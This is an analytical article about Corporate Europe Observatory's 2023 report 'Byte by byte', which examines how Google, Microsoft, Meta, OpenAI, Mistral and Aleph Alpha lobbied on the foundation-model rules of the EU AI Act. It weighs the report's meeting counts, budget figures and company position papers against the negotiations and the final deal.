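# "Byte by byte": Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation of Big Tech lobbying on the EU AI Act

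## What is the report, and what was being negotiated when it appeared?

*Byte by byte: How Big Tech undermined the AI Act* is Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation into corporate lobbying on the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, published in November 2023. Big Tech means the largest US technology companies, here chiefly Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The report also gives a large role to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and a close partner of Microsoft. At the time, the EU's institutions were in their last round of talks on the law and had still not agreed what to require of foundation models. Developers train these models on broad data, and other people can then adapt them to many tasks. The model behind ChatGPT is one example. The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI models", which means roughly the same thing.

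### The group and its earlier study

Corporate Europe Observatory is a Brussels research and campaign group that works to "expose and challenge the privileged access and influence" of corporations and their lobbyists in EU policy making, according to its web page *Who we are*. It takes no money from corporations or EU institutions and is funded by individual donations and foundation grants, which came to €980,178 in 2023. The grants it lists for 2024 include €149,000 from the Adessium Foundation and €129,570 from the Open Society Initiative for Europe, part of the philanthropic network that George Soros founded. It also lists €70,167 from Reset, which says it aims to stop Big Tech companies "from profiting off public harm". Corporate Europe Observatory (2020) announced that Transparify, which rates how openly organisations disclose their funding, had given it the top mark of five stars.

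The group is open about taking a side, as it is about its funding. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Annual Review 2023* (2024) lists "building movements" among its methods, alongside investigations and briefings for journalists, and *Byte by byte* ends by comparing Big Tech to the tobacco industry, which the group wants lawmakers to keep at a distance. Its conclusions are those of an advocate and should be judged separately from the papers it obtained from the Swedish government, which anyone can check because it published them in full.

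*Byte by byte* continues the group's February 2023 study, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). Schyns traced the AI Act from the first proposal to the end of 2022, using documents obtained under freedom of information law, records of lobby meetings in the European Parliament, and interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. Schyns concluded that US technology companies had tried to keep general-purpose AI out of the law, partly through associations they fund or belong to. The duties would then have fallen on the businesses that build products on these companies' models. The November investigation covers the same dispute after ChatGPT had caused it to be widely reported.

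### How the EU makes a law

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament, made up of publicly elected members (MEPs), and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then amend the proposal separately. In Parliament, MEPs called rapporteurs prepare a position and steer it towards a vote. The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it looks for a position the others can accept.

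Parliament and Council must agree on the same text. Once each has a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that usually takes several meetings. TIME describes the Commission's role there as an "honest broker". The public sees little of the drafts during the talks. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that this secrecy favours well-connected lobbyists and has petitioned to end it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration, has asked Parliament to consider publishing trilogue documents proactively.

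The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency, sets out the timeline for the AI Act. The Commission made its proposal on 21 April 2021, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The first trilogue took place the same day, with others on 18 July, 2 and 3 October, and 24 October. The negotiators planned the next for 6 December and were in a hurry because Parliament faced elections in 2024.

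### From no rules to Article 28b

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on high-risk systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing. Chatbots would have had to meet only some transparency requirements, and most other AI would have faced no new duties. The scheme had no category for a model without a fixed use. In Council minutes quoted by Schyns, the Commission explained that it had not defined general-purpose AI because "only high-risk use is regulated". Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* reported that some experts later complained they had warned officials about this gap when work on the law began.

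The Council added the concept of general-purpose AI to its draft in November 2021. During its presidency in 2022, France proposed duties for providers of general-purpose systems that were lighter than those for high-risk systems and based on the providers' own internal checks. (A year later, France was leading the resistance to such duties.) The Czech presidency that followed wanted high-risk general-purpose AI to meet every obligation for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

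The position that the Council adopted in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, did not go that far. Some high-risk requirements would also cover general-purpose AI that might become part of a high-risk system. But according to the Council's press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), a later implementing act, a set of detailed rules under the main law, would specify how to apply them after a consultation and an impact assessment. Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI*, took this to mean that the Council wanted to regulate such systems like high-risk ones. Schyns said it kicked the can down the road by at least a year and a half. Both readings have some merit, since the Council had accepted the principle but postponed decisions on nearly all of the substance.

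Parliament's co-rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. By March 2023 they had proposed to classify as high-risk any system that produces complex text without human oversight, which would have included ChatGPT. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". In mid-March the two also proposed duties specific to general-purpose AI. According to Meyer, providers would have had to submit to external audits of performance, predictability, safety and interpretability, look for biases in their training data, and document the risks they could not remove.

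Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, a count given by GALA (2023), a network of lawyers. The high-risk label for ChatGPT-like systems had gone. In its place stood a new Article 28b for foundation models, whatever their use. Under the text of the European Parliament, the provider of such a model had to do the following:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
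- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias;
- test the model and keep it at appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life;
- apply standards for saving energy, once these existed, and make the model's energy use measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let businesses further down the chain meet their own duties, and keep the documentation for ten years;
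- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Article 28b also applied to open-source models, which anyone may download and reuse.

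Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change between March and June to lobbying, which it says appears "to have been successful". The text was softened in part. The March draft included external audits, while the June version only mentioned independent experts, introduced with "such as", which left it unclear whether a provider would have to use them. Much else changed little, including the checks on training data and the duty to record risks that a provider could not remove. Parliament mainly gave up the high-risk classification, and Voss's objection shows that there was opposition to it within Parliament too. The timing is consistent with the group's explanation but does not prove it. Companies found Article 28b too onerous, while Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil society network, thought it much narrower than Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems.

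### The tiered approach

The duties Parliament proposed applied to every foundation model, and several governments thought that too broad. The Commission suggested a compromise at the October meeting in Strasbourg, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023), which drew on press accounts. All foundation models would follow basic good practice such as documentation and testing, and some would face further obligations such as outside audits. This was the start of the tiered approach, which would put heavier duties on the most capable models.

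The Spanish presidency developed the idea into three tiers, which became public on 17 October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a critical statement published a week later, describes them. Tier one set transparency requirements for all foundation models. Tier two added requirements for "very capable" models, which regulators would identify by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Tier three covered very widely used general-purpose systems, with thresholds based on the number of registered business or private users. For the very capable models, the negotiators were considering regular outside vetting, independent audits and a duty to manage risks. The Future Society, a think tank that Corporate Europe Observatory cites, expected about ten providers to fall into that group, including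 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

The European AI Forum, an association of AI companies whose statement the German start-up Aleph Alpha co-signed, accepted the idea of tiers but objected to defining them by training compute. It argued that training compute has no bearing on the risk a model poses and does not correlate with its capabilities, that lawmakers would have to keep updating the threshold, and that companies could easily get round it. The claim about capabilities goes too far. Developers pay for more compute because it has generally produced more capable models. The concern about updating is sounder, because better training methods keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

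Taylor Wessing reported that a deal on tiers seemed close after the meeting of 24 October. But Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) pointed out that the negotiators had yet to agree which models would count as "high impact".

### Regulate the model, or only its uses?

These drafts reflected a disagreement about whether the law should regulate AI technology itself or only its applications. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should address "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". France, Germany and Italy made much the same argument in November, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported.

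There is a good case for this view. The same model can help one customer write a birthday poem and another rank job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's rights. The business that deploys the model knows who will be affected and what harm a mistake could do, while the developer may know neither. The Act's wording also supports the argument, because its high-risk rules require accuracy and record-keeping appropriate to a system's "intended purpose", and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to measure these against. In a 2022 open letter to the Czech presidency, which Schyns quotes, Microsoft argued that the maker of a tool cannot comply with requirements that depend on the tool's purpose without knowing what that purpose is.

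The case for regulating foundation models themselves starts with flaws that exist before anyone deploys them. Jascha Bareis argues in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that a security gap or discriminatory bias in a foundation model can spread into all the applications built on it. If the law applies only to uses, compliance costs and liability shift from a few very large companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller firms. A small firm that rents access to a model usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so it would struggle to fix such flaws. Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Schyns that the alliance had advised its members not to sign an industry letter against rules for general-purpose AI because it saw no benefit for them in signing.

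The argument from purpose works well against the high-risk label of March 2023 but much less well against Article 28b, because a developer can examine its data, measure energy use, write documentation and summarise copyrighted material without knowing who the customers will be. Only the duty to foresee risks, such as those to health and democracy, requires guessing how the model will be used, and the text limits that duty to what is "reasonably foreseeable". Lawmakers could also regulate both the model and its uses, as Parliament's position did.

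### A verdict before the outcome

Early in *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory argues that technology companies had "disproportionate, often top-level, access" to policymakers in 2023, and that Big Tech had used it to keep most of the "much-needed requirements" for foundation models out of the law. Meeting records can show access, and position papers can show what companies asked for, even while talks are still going on. But showing that the lobbying succeeded requires comparing those requests with the finished law, which did not yet exist in November 2023.

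Some of what the group objected to had already happened. Parliament had dropped the high-risk label, and in late October the negotiators had agreed in principle on a high-risk filter, a rule that would let providers judge for themselves that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. But it was too early to say that rules on foundation models had been "undermined". The group itself wrote that the issue "remains under heated political discussion", and that Parliament's negotiators had walked out of the latest meeting after France, Germany and Italy opposed any such rules. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, still found the Council divided, while Parliament insisted on requirements and the Commission backed two tiers.

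*Byte by byte* considers three possible outcomes: much weaker rules for foundation models, no rules for them, or a delay to the whole Act. Corporate Europe Observatory believed each would benefit Big Tech. The report does not discuss a fourth outcome, in which substantial binding duties survived. The law that the EU published in July 2024 does contain a chapter on general-purpose AI models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) notes, but that does not show how much of Parliament's text the law kept.

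Corporate Europe Observatory had announced a result too early once before. The summary of its February study, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, said that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results" because Parliament and Council had both postponed the question of general-purpose AI. But four months later Parliament voted for Article 28b.

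## What evidence does the report give of Big Tech's lobbying, and how was it received?

*Byte by byte* draws mainly on counts of lobby meetings and on position papers that companies sent to EU governments. Corporate Europe Observatory also gives figures on lobbying budgets and claims that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the negotiations.

### Who met whom

To study lobbying of the European Parliament, Corporate Europe Observatory used data from Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's public records. On 12 October 2023, Parltrack collected records of the 51,846 lobby meetings that MEPs had published, including 12,924 held that year. The group counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or a related field mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. It then used public information to sort the lobbyists into industry, trade associations, civil society, academia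 and public bodies, and left the category blank where it found no information.

The search found 277 meetings on AI in 2023, about 2% of that year's total. Industry and trade associations accounted for 185, or 67%, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings, and OpenAI, a newcomer, had seven. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when Parliament's co-rapporteurs proposed duties for general-purpose AI. Only 52 meetings came after Parliament's vote in June.

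Lobbyists then turned to the Commission, where meetings on AI peaked in June and July. Commissioners, their private offices and other senior officials reported 97 such meetings in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten, two fewer than all civil society organisations combined. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day, according to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by Corporate Europe Observatory researcher Bram Vranken.

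"Industry" is a much wider category than Big Tech, however. Google's ten meetings make up 12% of the 84 industry meetings, and the category can include firms with opposing interests. A meeting with the European Digital SME Alliance, which saw no benefit for its members in the campaign against rules for general-purpose AI, would also count. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release, *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act*, described the Parliament figure as meetings "on the AI Act", but the group's search terms would also have picked up meetings on other AI topics, such as AI in hospitals.

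### Why 86% became 78%

In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the corporate share of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 at 78%, without explaining why it had previously said 86%. The explanation is probably in the *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) by LobbyControl, a German lobbying watchdog that often works with Corporate Europe Observatory. LobbyControl counted 120 meetings for the year, of which 93 (77.5%) were with companies and their associations and 21 were with civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory had prepared these figures itself, according to LobbyControl's note on methods, *Methodik zu den Zahlen und Daten im EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (2024).

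The group published its first count on 17 November, so it left out the last six weeks of the year and may have missed earlier meetings that officials reported late. The later count has 23 more meetings. If nobody reclassified the older ones, only nine of the 23 were with industry, and another nine were with civil society. The 86% was therefore a reasonable figure for the year so far, but 78% is the better figure for 2023 as a whole.

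*Byte by byte* does not compare either percentage with figures for other subjects. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint study with Corporate Europe Observatory, cites a finding by the news outlet Table.Media that NGOs had 22% of lobby meetings on all subjects with commissioners' private offices under the Commission in power in 2023. On AI, civil society had 12% of senior Commission meetings by the November count and 17.5% by the full-year count. The two sources may not sort organisations in the same way. Still, the comparison suggests that industry dominated discussions on AI more than it usually dominates meetings with the Commission, though by a fairly small margin on the full-year count.

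### Missing meetings, and what access achieved

The records are incomplete in both institutions. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) notes that since 2019 only MEPs in key positions, such as rapporteurs, have had to publish their meetings. Parliament extended the duty to all MEPs in late 2023, and LobbyControl found that those who ignored the rules had faced no consequences. Most of the 277 meetings may therefore come from MEPs who had to report or chose to. If the MEPs who publish voluntarily also meet more campaigners, the true industry share was higher than 67%, but the records don't show whether they do.

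At the Commission, the count leaves out the less senior officials who do much of the detailed work on a law. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to fill this gap in May 2023 with a request, *Meetings on the AI Act* (Vranken, 2023), for all records of contacts between outside groups and three units of DG Connect, the Commission department that handled the Act. The Commission missed its July deadline, did not answer two reminders, and then missed an extended deadline of 10 November, a week before *Byte by byte* came out. Public data on such contacts has since improved. Kergueno (2025) announced in *New data, more corporate access* that Transparency International EU's tracking website had added meetings with management-level Commission staff.

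Even a complete list would show access rather than influence. For example, Parliament voted for Article 28b, on foundation models, even though industry's share of its meetings had been rising in the months before. Vranken acknowledged this when Narayanan (2023) interviewed him about the report for *In A Byte*. He said that MEPs had given way on crucial points, but "they still pushed through with regulating foundation models despite the heavy lobbying presence".

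The group's later statements were less careful. In December, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* called the deadlock over foundation models "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying", although Vranken had told Narayanan that what "really changed matters" was the involvement of European start-ups. The statement also said visits by the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had "resulted in" the 86% figure, though a few visits cannot account for 84 meetings.

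The report has little direct evidence of what lobbyists told MEPs, because freedom of information requests do not cover MEPs' own meetings. It relies on the account of Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP. She recalled that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". She said that members of Microsoft's ethics team, whom she met in March, wanted voluntary commitments instead of binding ones. Her account fits Microsoft's request to the Commission that month for rules that covered only applications.

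### Lobbying budgets

The technology sector's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. These figures come from an earlier study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which covered 651 companies between August 2021 and August 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Companies in digital sector have substantially increased budget allocated to lobbying activities* (2023). The ten largest spenders accounted for almost €40 million. (In the interview with Narayanan, Vranken gave the new total as €130 million, but the 16% increase he mentioned fits only €113 million.)

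The proposal to regulate general-purpose AI can explain very little of the increase, although Corporate Europe Observatory says that the two "coincided". The budgets cover lobbying on every EU law, and in 2022 the companies were also fighting the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of large platforms. Companies declare spending from a past financial year, so much of the money in the August 2023 total was probably spent before March 2023. Consumer prices in the euro area also rose by about 15% between the two dates, so the sector's total hardly grew in real terms. The largest firms' budgets must have grown faster, since the group attributes most of the increase to them.

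The growth since then has been much clearer. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the sector's total had reached €151 million in October 2025. The most recent figure, €73 million from 2026, covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that each declare at least €1 million, so it does not indicate a fall. Their combined spending has risen by 57.8% since 2020. Meta declares more than €10 million a year, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. All these sums are self-declared, and LobbyControl calls the EU's register "riddled with inaccurate data", with some budgets that look too low and others implausibly high.

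Spending and access are not closely related either. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) summarises a Financial Times analysis in which Google spends €4.5 million on lobbying, less than half as much as Meta. Yet Google is one of three US companies that each have more meetings with the Commission and Parliament than any European company. It also topped the Commission's list of meetings on AI in 2023.

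### What the companies asked for

The position papers are stronger evidence because in them the companies state their aims in their own words. Google and Microsoft each sent several papers to EU governments during the trilogues, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. The table shows the positions the report quotes or describes.

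| Subject | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | Remove references to them | No specific request quoted | No specific request quoted |
| Telling people that AI is involved | Only for "image, audio and video" | Only for "deep fakes" | No specific request quoted |
| Summary of copyrighted training data | Remove: "disproportionate and burdensome" | Remove: "unnecessary and difficult to implement" | The Act is "not the right place to regulate copyright" |
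| Environmental reporting | Refer to "energy efficiency", not "environmental impact" | Objected | Objected |
| Models the rules should cover | Only the most capable | In September, only the most capable, and only in high-risk uses; in October, reject the proposed top tier | No specific request quoted |

Corporate Europe Observatory says that Big Tech as a whole found checks by independent experts cumbersome and wanted to do all checking internally, but the only specific request it quotes is Microsoft's. Parliament's text mentioned outside experts only as an example. Deleting the example would still have mattered, because regulators could later have used it to insist on outside checks.

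The requests on disclosure are harder to interpret because the quotations are only a few words long and do not show which transparency duty the companies meant. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the companies' wording would have freed ChatGPT and similar chatbots from transparency duties because it leaves out text. That is a fair reading if the companies meant the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but "image, audio and video" and "deep fakes" better fit a duty to label generated content. Leaving text out of a labelling rule would have been a smaller concession, though still a useful one for companies that were adding AI-written answers to their search engines.

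Google, Microsoft and Meta agreed most closely on copyright. All three opposed the rule requiring a summary of copyrighted training data, and Corporate Europe Observatory points out that rights holders had sued all of them. Google and Microsoft complained about the work involved, while Meta argued that the rule belonged in a different law. Microsoft's proposed two-word change to the environmental duty would have narrowed it considerably. A model can use little energy for each answer and still consume a great deal of electricity and water if millions of people use it every day.

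Meta sent governments a 134-page table of amendments. Trilogue negotiators work from a four-column document that shows the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of each article, followed by the draft agreement. Meta copied this layout but replaced the draft agreement with "Meta's suggestion", and gave reasons for rewriting dozens of articles and sub-articles. Officials could have pasted any suggestion they liked straight into the negotiating text. Corporate Europe Observatory is right that few campaign groups could afford to produce such a document.

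The table also makes Meta's influence unusually easy to test, because anyone can compare its fourth column with the law that followed. Even close matches would need careful interpretation. Suresh and colleagues, who used language models to compare lobby groups' position papers with MEPs' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019, stress that a match shows only that the two sides probably hold similar views. The lobby group may have influenced the MEP, or the MEP may have agreed with it from the start.

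The US government also lobbied. In August 2023 it sent European policymakers a non-paper, an unofficial position paper, with specific "suggested edits". Schyns had already reported an American push to change the Council's position. One of the August edits said that the experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent. This was milder than Microsoft's request, since it would have kept the experts but lowered the standard for choosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory presents the non-paper as support for the companies but does not claim that they had asked for it.

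### Where Microsoft and Google differed

Microsoft was more willing than Google to accept rules for foundation models. It preferred Parliament's "more targeted approach" to the Council's, which it thought would classify too many low-risk systems as high-risk. It asked for changes to make the duties "feasible", including an exemption for models that a developer does not place on the market. By 13 October it was telling governments that the Act should cover "only" the most capable models. That would have exempted most developers, but Microsoft now accepted that the law would regulate some models themselves, which it had opposed in March.

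Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for very capable models altogether. It said the plan was like regulating the details of how a factory makes a car instead of crash-testing the car. That is a fair criticism of the training-compute threshold, which measures how a developer built a model, but not of the outside vetting that the negotiators were considering for the same tier, because vetting a finished model is a kind of crash test.

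These differences make it harder to identify a single Big Tech position or to say that Big Tech won or lost. A law with duties only for the most capable models would have given Microsoft much of what it asked for in October, but Google would not have got its main request.

### Did Microsoft have inside knowledge?

Corporate Europe Observatory says that the press first reported the tiered approach on 17 October. In an updated paper dated four days earlier, Microsoft had asked for a focus on "the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". The group concludes that the company clearly had "insider knowledge" of the talks. It also quotes an anonymous European technology expert as saying that Microsoft's lobbyists "detect everything".

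Microsoft's paper does not prove that the company had an inside source. In early September Google had already asked for rules that would apply to "only the most capable foundation models", so the idea was familiar before the Spanish presidency drew up its tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory itself describes Parliament's June position as "tier-based". The Commission had also suggested its two-tier compromise at the negotiators' meeting in early October, more than a week before the paper's date of 13 October. If any journalist described that compromise before then, Microsoft needed no inside source. The sentence the group quotes also contains none of the details specific to the Spanish plan, such as the compute threshold or the separate tier for widely used systems.

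Still, someone may well have told Microsoft about the talks. The company revised its position soon after the October meeting, and its reference to "anticipated" models resembles the planned top tier, which was meant for capabilities beyond the current state of the art. Google's paper may be better evidence of a leak than Microsoft's. Corporate Europe Observatory says that Google called for the tier to be rejected "a couple of days later", so Google knew of a specific proposal. The group does not give the exact date, but if Google wrote before 17 October, it had either seen earlier press coverage or heard from someone close to the negotiations.

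### Reception

The report was taken up mainly by people who already shared its concerns. Narayanan interviewed Vranken for The Citizens, a campaigning media organisation, and did not challenge his figures. Vranken wrote the article in Social Europe himself. LobbyControl cited the Parliament count in its 2024 report and warned that the count stops at 12 October.

Larger news outlets have covered the two groups' studies of lobbying budgets. Kroet reported the €151 million figure for Euronews, and Eydlin (2026), in *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen*, reported the €73 million figure for the German newspaper Die Zeit. Both articles repeat the groups' totals, so they show public interest in the subject but do not independently confirm the figures.

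None of this coverage includes an independent recount of the AI meetings, a scholarly assessment of the report, or a rebuttal from Google, Microsoft, Meta or the Commission. Their absence is little evidence of whether the lobbying worked, since the companies would have found it hard to deny writing their own papers and the Commission itself had published the records of its senior officials' meetings. In *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, the Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta and others to respond to a later Corporate Europe Observatory report on their lobbying against the planned Digital Fairness Act.

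## What part did Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the open-source argument play?

By mid-October 2023 Microsoft had accepted that the AI Act would regulate the most capable foundation models. Less than a month later, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for such models. France and Germany each had a national champion to protect, a domestic company that a government favours against foreign rivals. These were Mistral AI, a Paris start-up only a few months old, and Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company founded in 2019. Corporate Europe Observatory gave the two companies a minor role in *Byte by byte* and a decisive one in a follow-up four months later.

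### The start-ups in the November report

*Byte by byte* presents Mistral and Aleph Alpha mainly as the reason European governments took Big Tech's side. France hoped Mistral would produce a "European ChatGPT". The company had 18 employees and had raised €105 million four weeks after its launch. Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million. A source with knowledge of the trilogues told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany increasingly supported the French position. The report says Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on a new French government committee on AI alongside Google and Meta, but it lists no meetings between either start-up and a minister.

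Most of the lobbying that "Byte by byte" does describe was public and came from Cédric O, France's state secretary for digital affairs until May 2022 and later a co-founder of Mistral and its public affairs adviser. O wrote that the planned rules for foundation models would be "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in summer 2023 with O in charge of EU relations, according to Vranken's article in Social Europe.

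At the end of June 2023, two weeks after Parliament adopted Article 28b, 150 European companies signed an open letter against it. O started the letter with René Obermann, who chairs the board of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund La Famiglia had invested in Mistral. The signatories warned that companies "developing and implementing" foundation models would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and that a "critical productivity gap" would open between Europe and the United States. Many of the signatories were more likely to buy such models than to build them, so the rules they opposed were partly meant to protect them. The letter is good evidence that opposition reached well beyond Big Tech.

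Corporate Europe Observatory also points to the start-ups' American connections. Mistral's founders had worked for Meta and Google, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had invested in the company. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, had worked for Apple, and Hewlett Packard was an investor. These ties are common among AI start-ups and do not show that either company was lobbying on behalf of anyone else.

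### How the talks broke down

A deal on the tiered approach had seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October. At the end of October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Robert Habeck, the German economics minister, said afterwards that Europe needed "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Corporate Europe Observatory thought he sounded like a spokesperson for the industry, although he did accept some regulation of general-purpose AI.

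Accounts date the breakdown to either 9 or 10 November, probably because it happened over two meetings. On 9 November, the three governments opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of a Council working party, where national officials prepare the Council's position. Talks between the institutions broke down the next day, when Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because the Council side could no longer negotiate on the tiers.

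*Byte by byte* came out a week later. Just after that, a non-paper from the three governments became public. It proposed replacing the tiers with self-regulation. Developers of foundation models would follow a code of conduct and explain in "model cards" how they had trained their models, as Eulerpool's *Critical two weeks directional switches for Germany* reported. The governments called this self-regulation mandatory, but at first a developer would have faced no penalty for breaking the code. Parliament still insisted on binding rules. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, worked with the University of Amsterdam on amendments that would have gone further, including compulsory human rights impact assessments for models.

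The final trilogue began on 6 December. The next day, the law professor Philipp Hacker told a press briefing that the Act was in better shape than people had expected two days earlier and that the negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models (Science Media Center, 2023). After some 36 hours of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on the whole Act that included binding duties for the developers of these models, so the three governments did not get the pure self-regulation they had proposed.

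### What the March 2024 follow-up added

Shortly before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) published new research with LobbyControl and Observatoire des Multinationales, a French group that investigates large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory now argued that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". The main new evidence was about the two companies' access to people in power.

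Just over two months after its founding, Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, to discuss generative AI. President Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state announce something based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that the dinner influenced France's position on the AI Act. But Polu was describing his own experience, and the quoted post does not mention the Act, so the announcement could have been about funding or another AI policy.

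The German evidence is more substantial. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and the digital affairs minister, Volker Wissing. Andrulis also attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg in August, where he met the entire government. In lobby papers that LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only applications of AI, not the models. This became the German government's position.

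Aleph Alpha first entered the German lobby register on 17 August 2023, more than two months into this period, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). The government had its own reasons to seek contact, as an internal memo at Habeck's ministry had recommended in April 2023 that it become "visible" on AI because the media were covering the subject so widely.

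Felix Duffy of LobbyControl said in a joint press statement with Corporate Europe Observatory and other partners that this privileged access "led to a watering down of the rules", but the evidence does not prove that. Twelve meetings in six months is a lot for a small company, but the groups do not say how many campaigners or other companies the same ministers met. Aleph Alpha's papers match the German position, which suggests influence, but Microsoft had been making the same argument since March. Aleph Alpha was not entirely consistent either, since in October it co-signed a European AI Forum statement that accepted the idea of tiers for foundation models.

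During the negotiations, O had argued that the Act could kill Mistral, but both companies were content with the final text. Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis praised "significant improvements on the finish line".

### The open-source argument

Mistral relied heavily on the open-source argument, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not develop it in either publication. The developer of an open model publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned during training, so that others can run the model on their own computers and adapt it. Mistral released its first model this way in September 2023, during the trilogues.

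Mensch set out the argument in full on 12 May 2026 to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He said that he and his co-founders had seen an oligopoly forming while they worked for large US companies. Mistral released its models for anyone to modify and use anywhere, which he described as a way to decentralise the technology and displace established companies. He thought regulation works against this because only large firms can absorb the cost. Mistral can now afford the five people it employs on compliance, but he thought the same burden would frighten off someone starting a company, who might go to the United States instead.

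Open developers have a further difficulty with rules like Article 28b. They may earn nothing when people download a model, and they cannot see what users do with it. A duty to maintain a model's performance and safety throughout its life is much easier to meet for a company that runs the model on its own servers than for volunteers who publish it and move on.

Some open-source organisations lobbied on their own account. In July 2023 the code-hosting site GitHub, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Creative Commons, the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, and the think tank Open Future published joint recommendations for the Act. They wanted the duties for foundation models to be proportionate and to take account of how open projects work, and they asked lawmakers to clarify that sharing components in a public repository would not alone trigger the rules. These requests were more modest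 than the three governments' plan to have no binding rules. The group did have a tie to Big Tech, since Microsoft owns GitHub.

The argument about costs is weaker than it sounds. In June 2023 Stanford researchers scored ten foundation models against Parliament's draft. *Byte by byte* cites the study for its general finding that providers fell short. BLOOM, an open model built by a large research collaboration, came first with 36 points out of 48. Aleph Alpha's Luminous, which was not open, came last with five. Much of Article 28b required developers to disclose information, and a project that works in public has usually written that information down already.

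Publishing a model's weights also falls well short of full openness. A user who has only the weights can run and adapt the model but cannot see its training data, and so cannot check whether the data was biased or whether the developer had the right to use it. Mistral did not publish its training data, and after the deal Mensch said that the Act should not force the company to disclose business secrets. Aleph Alpha later released the weights of a model under a licence that rules out commercial use, according to Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha*. Open source usually means that anyone can use the model for any purpose, so this release did not qualify.

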